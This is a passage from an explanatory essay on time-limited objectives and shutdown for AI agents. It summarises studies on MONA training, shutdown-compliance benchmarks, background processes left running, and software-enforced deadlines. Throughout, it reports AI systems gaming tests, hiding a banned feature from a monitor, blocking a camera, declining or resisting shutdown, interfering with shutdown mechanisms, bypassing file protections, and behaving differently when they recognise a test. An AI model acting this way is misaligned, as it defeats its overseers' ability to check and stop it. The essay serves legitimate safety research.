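where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must give it without seeing how things turn out. A laundry agent trained this way would still work for 600 steps, but training would never reward a step for what it brought about later, only for how useful it looked to the overseer.

The aim is to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, when the trick takes several steps. Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings:

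- A language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and did better on a separate set of good ones.
- A language model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries, and a monitor hardly ever noticed. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality and did about as well as possible without it.
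- An agent in a small grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and eventually pushed in both, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

In the first two comparisons, both methods received the same rewards, so the difference came from how far back training credited steps for later rewards.

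MONA's drawback is that the agent misses good plans that its overseer can't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. The paper gives no general figure for the loss. In the grid, the agent needed a longer horizon to do its job when the approval was less accurate, but at some horizons it still performed well without the camera trick. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

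The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task, and its result was used as the approval for the summary. The summaries soon conveyed nationality again. MONA can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as telling the overseer what she wants to hear.

MONA also does not guarantee that the trained system has a short horizon. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, an agent with short-sighted training can still act on longer plans, just as a model trained to predict one token at a time can write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes one reason training would produce harmful long-term plans, but a network may have learned them elsewhere.

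### What current agents do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, 2026) measured how seven recent language models respond to shutdown requests during programming work. The researchers took recorded tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. They inserted 63,000 shutdown requests at various points in these recordings. The agent could check a digital signature to see whether a request came from its operator.

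With the signature check available, agents failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test on the two benchmarks without signatures. In another, they hid a false shutdown request in a file or query result, where the right response was to carry on. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false request |
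|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Some of the failures without a signature are therefore reasonable caution, since a stranger could easily stop an agent that obeys every such message. But caution doesn't explain all of them, because on SWE-chat 61 per cent of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. These explanations, which another AI model sorted into categories, may not be the real causes.

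The request most like a deadline warned the agent that it had used 95 per cent of its token budget and told it to stop immediately. Without signatures, this request had the highest failure rate of any, at 20.6 per cent on SWE-bench and 31.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench. Some agents treated the warning as a reason to hurry. Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A warning that time is short can evidently make a language model try to finish its work, even when the same message tells it to stop.

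This still doesn't test a deadline, because nobody told the agents at the start when they would have to stop. Biyani and colleagues also recorded only the agents' replies. They point out that a reply agreeing to terminate doesn't show that the process has ended, and that an agent that persuaded its operator never to ask it to stop would look perfectly compliant. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task.

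### Programs left running

An agent may report that a job has stopped when it hasn't. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three widely used coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, as though they were operating systems. It found that an agent's label for a background task can refer to a wrapper, the outer program that launched the work, instead of the process doing it. Stopping the task can then leave the process running. The result is the same as under formula B, but the cause can be a mix-up over names, so an agent that sincerely tried to stop everything could still fail.

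All three agents also accepted the time a tool gave them. An agent that relies on such a tool to keep its deadline will stop at the wrong moment if the tool is wrong.

Li and colleagues tested whether such protections hold but didn't measure how often they fail in ordinary use. Neither their study nor *ShutdownMod* shows how often an agent that knows its deadline has everything shut down when the deadline passes, which is the most useful figure for time-limited objectives.

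### From the test to ordinary use

An agent that stops reliably in tests might not stop once deployed. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* proves that it will under certain conditions. Suppose that, in the test setting, every policy within ε of the best possible score shuts down within N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best score shuts down within N + 1 steps on average.

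The theorem requires that the new setting have no state that closely resembles being off but lets the agent leave. Suppose the test computer has a real off state, but the owner's home computer has a sleep mode instead. In sleep mode, the agent can earn a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of waking itself at each step. By the paper's measure, the two settings can be almost identical, yet nearly optimal agents shut down on the test computer and never do on the home computer. The paper calls this "playing dead".

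An average run time is also a poor substitute for a deadline. According to the paper, anyone can make a setting pass by adding a 1-in-N chance of forced shutdown at every step, which brings the average down to N steps or fewer whatever the agent does. With N = 600, an agent that never tries to stop would still be running after 600 steps in about 37 per cent of runs. The paper's definition could be made stricter by counting an agent as safe only if it shuts down within a set time, or without creating helpers elsewhere, though the paper notes that the helpers may be hard to count.

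A second theorem covers language models and doesn't assume that they are close to optimal. A small change to a prompt slightly changes the numbers a model uses to represent it, and the theorem limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as those numbers change. The paper says that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. Fable 5's results on Terminal-Bench suggest why this limitation matters. The model always complied when it could check signatures, but failed to comply 23 per cent of the time when it couldn't. The requests used the same words in both cases, so a difference in the surrounding instructions was enough to change its behaviour a great deal.

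A model may also behave well because it recognizes a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models judge the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the judges' average of 0.81 for transcripts of real use. Shutdown tests built from real conversations are therefore better evidence about ordinary use, at least if the tested models detect tests from the same clues as the judges.

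### Deadlines that software enforces

The owner can also enforce the deadline in software, whether or not the agent has learned a time-limited objective. A language model does nothing unless another program sends it text and carries out its replies, and that program can stop at the deadline.

In many agents, the model's output determines when a run ends. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) surveyed 17 toolkits for building agents. In OpenAI's, for example, a run normally ends when the model produces a final text of the right type without calling a tool. Other toolkits stop on a signal from the surrounding program, or after a set number of turns. The survey calls such a hard limit a "backstop, not evidence of task completion". Such a limit suits a deadline, which should hold whether or not the task is finished.

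Developers don't always put the backstop in the right place. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat without an effective limit. Their program flagged 74 loops, and they confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. In one project, the software kept calling the model as long as its replies included web search requests, with no limit on time or the number of calls. Toolkits usually offer such limits, but developers leave them out, set them badly or attach them to the wrong part of the program. Hou and colleagues found these faults by reading code, so their results show where an agent could run indefinitely, but not how often one has.

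A correctly placed turn limit stops only the main program's next turn, not a background process that the agent has already started. This is another form of formula B's weakness. Li and colleagues found a related gap in file protection, where an agent could use the command line to make a change that its file tool had blocked. They argue that a protection should be impossible to bypass or tamper with, and simple enough to verify, and that rules written in a prompt meet none of these conditions. Their argument applies to a deadline stated only in the agent's instructions.

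The owner gets better coverage by running the agent and everything it starts inside one isolated part of a computer and shutting that part down at step 600. This would stop the folding machine's controller and any local copy of the agent, but not a script on another company's server. For today's agents, this is probably the more dependable kind of deadline, because engineers can inspect the code that enforces it and can't yet find a deadline by inspecting a trained network. But it doesn't change the agent's motives, so an agent that would gain from running longer still has Russell's reason to get around the limit, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way.

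An enforced deadline can also hide the fact that an agent doesn't have the goal of stopping by then. If the software always cuts the agent off at ten minutes, nobody learns what it would have done at eleven. To find out, the owner could tell the agent that it has ten minutes, set the real cut-off at twenty, and watch what is still running between those times.
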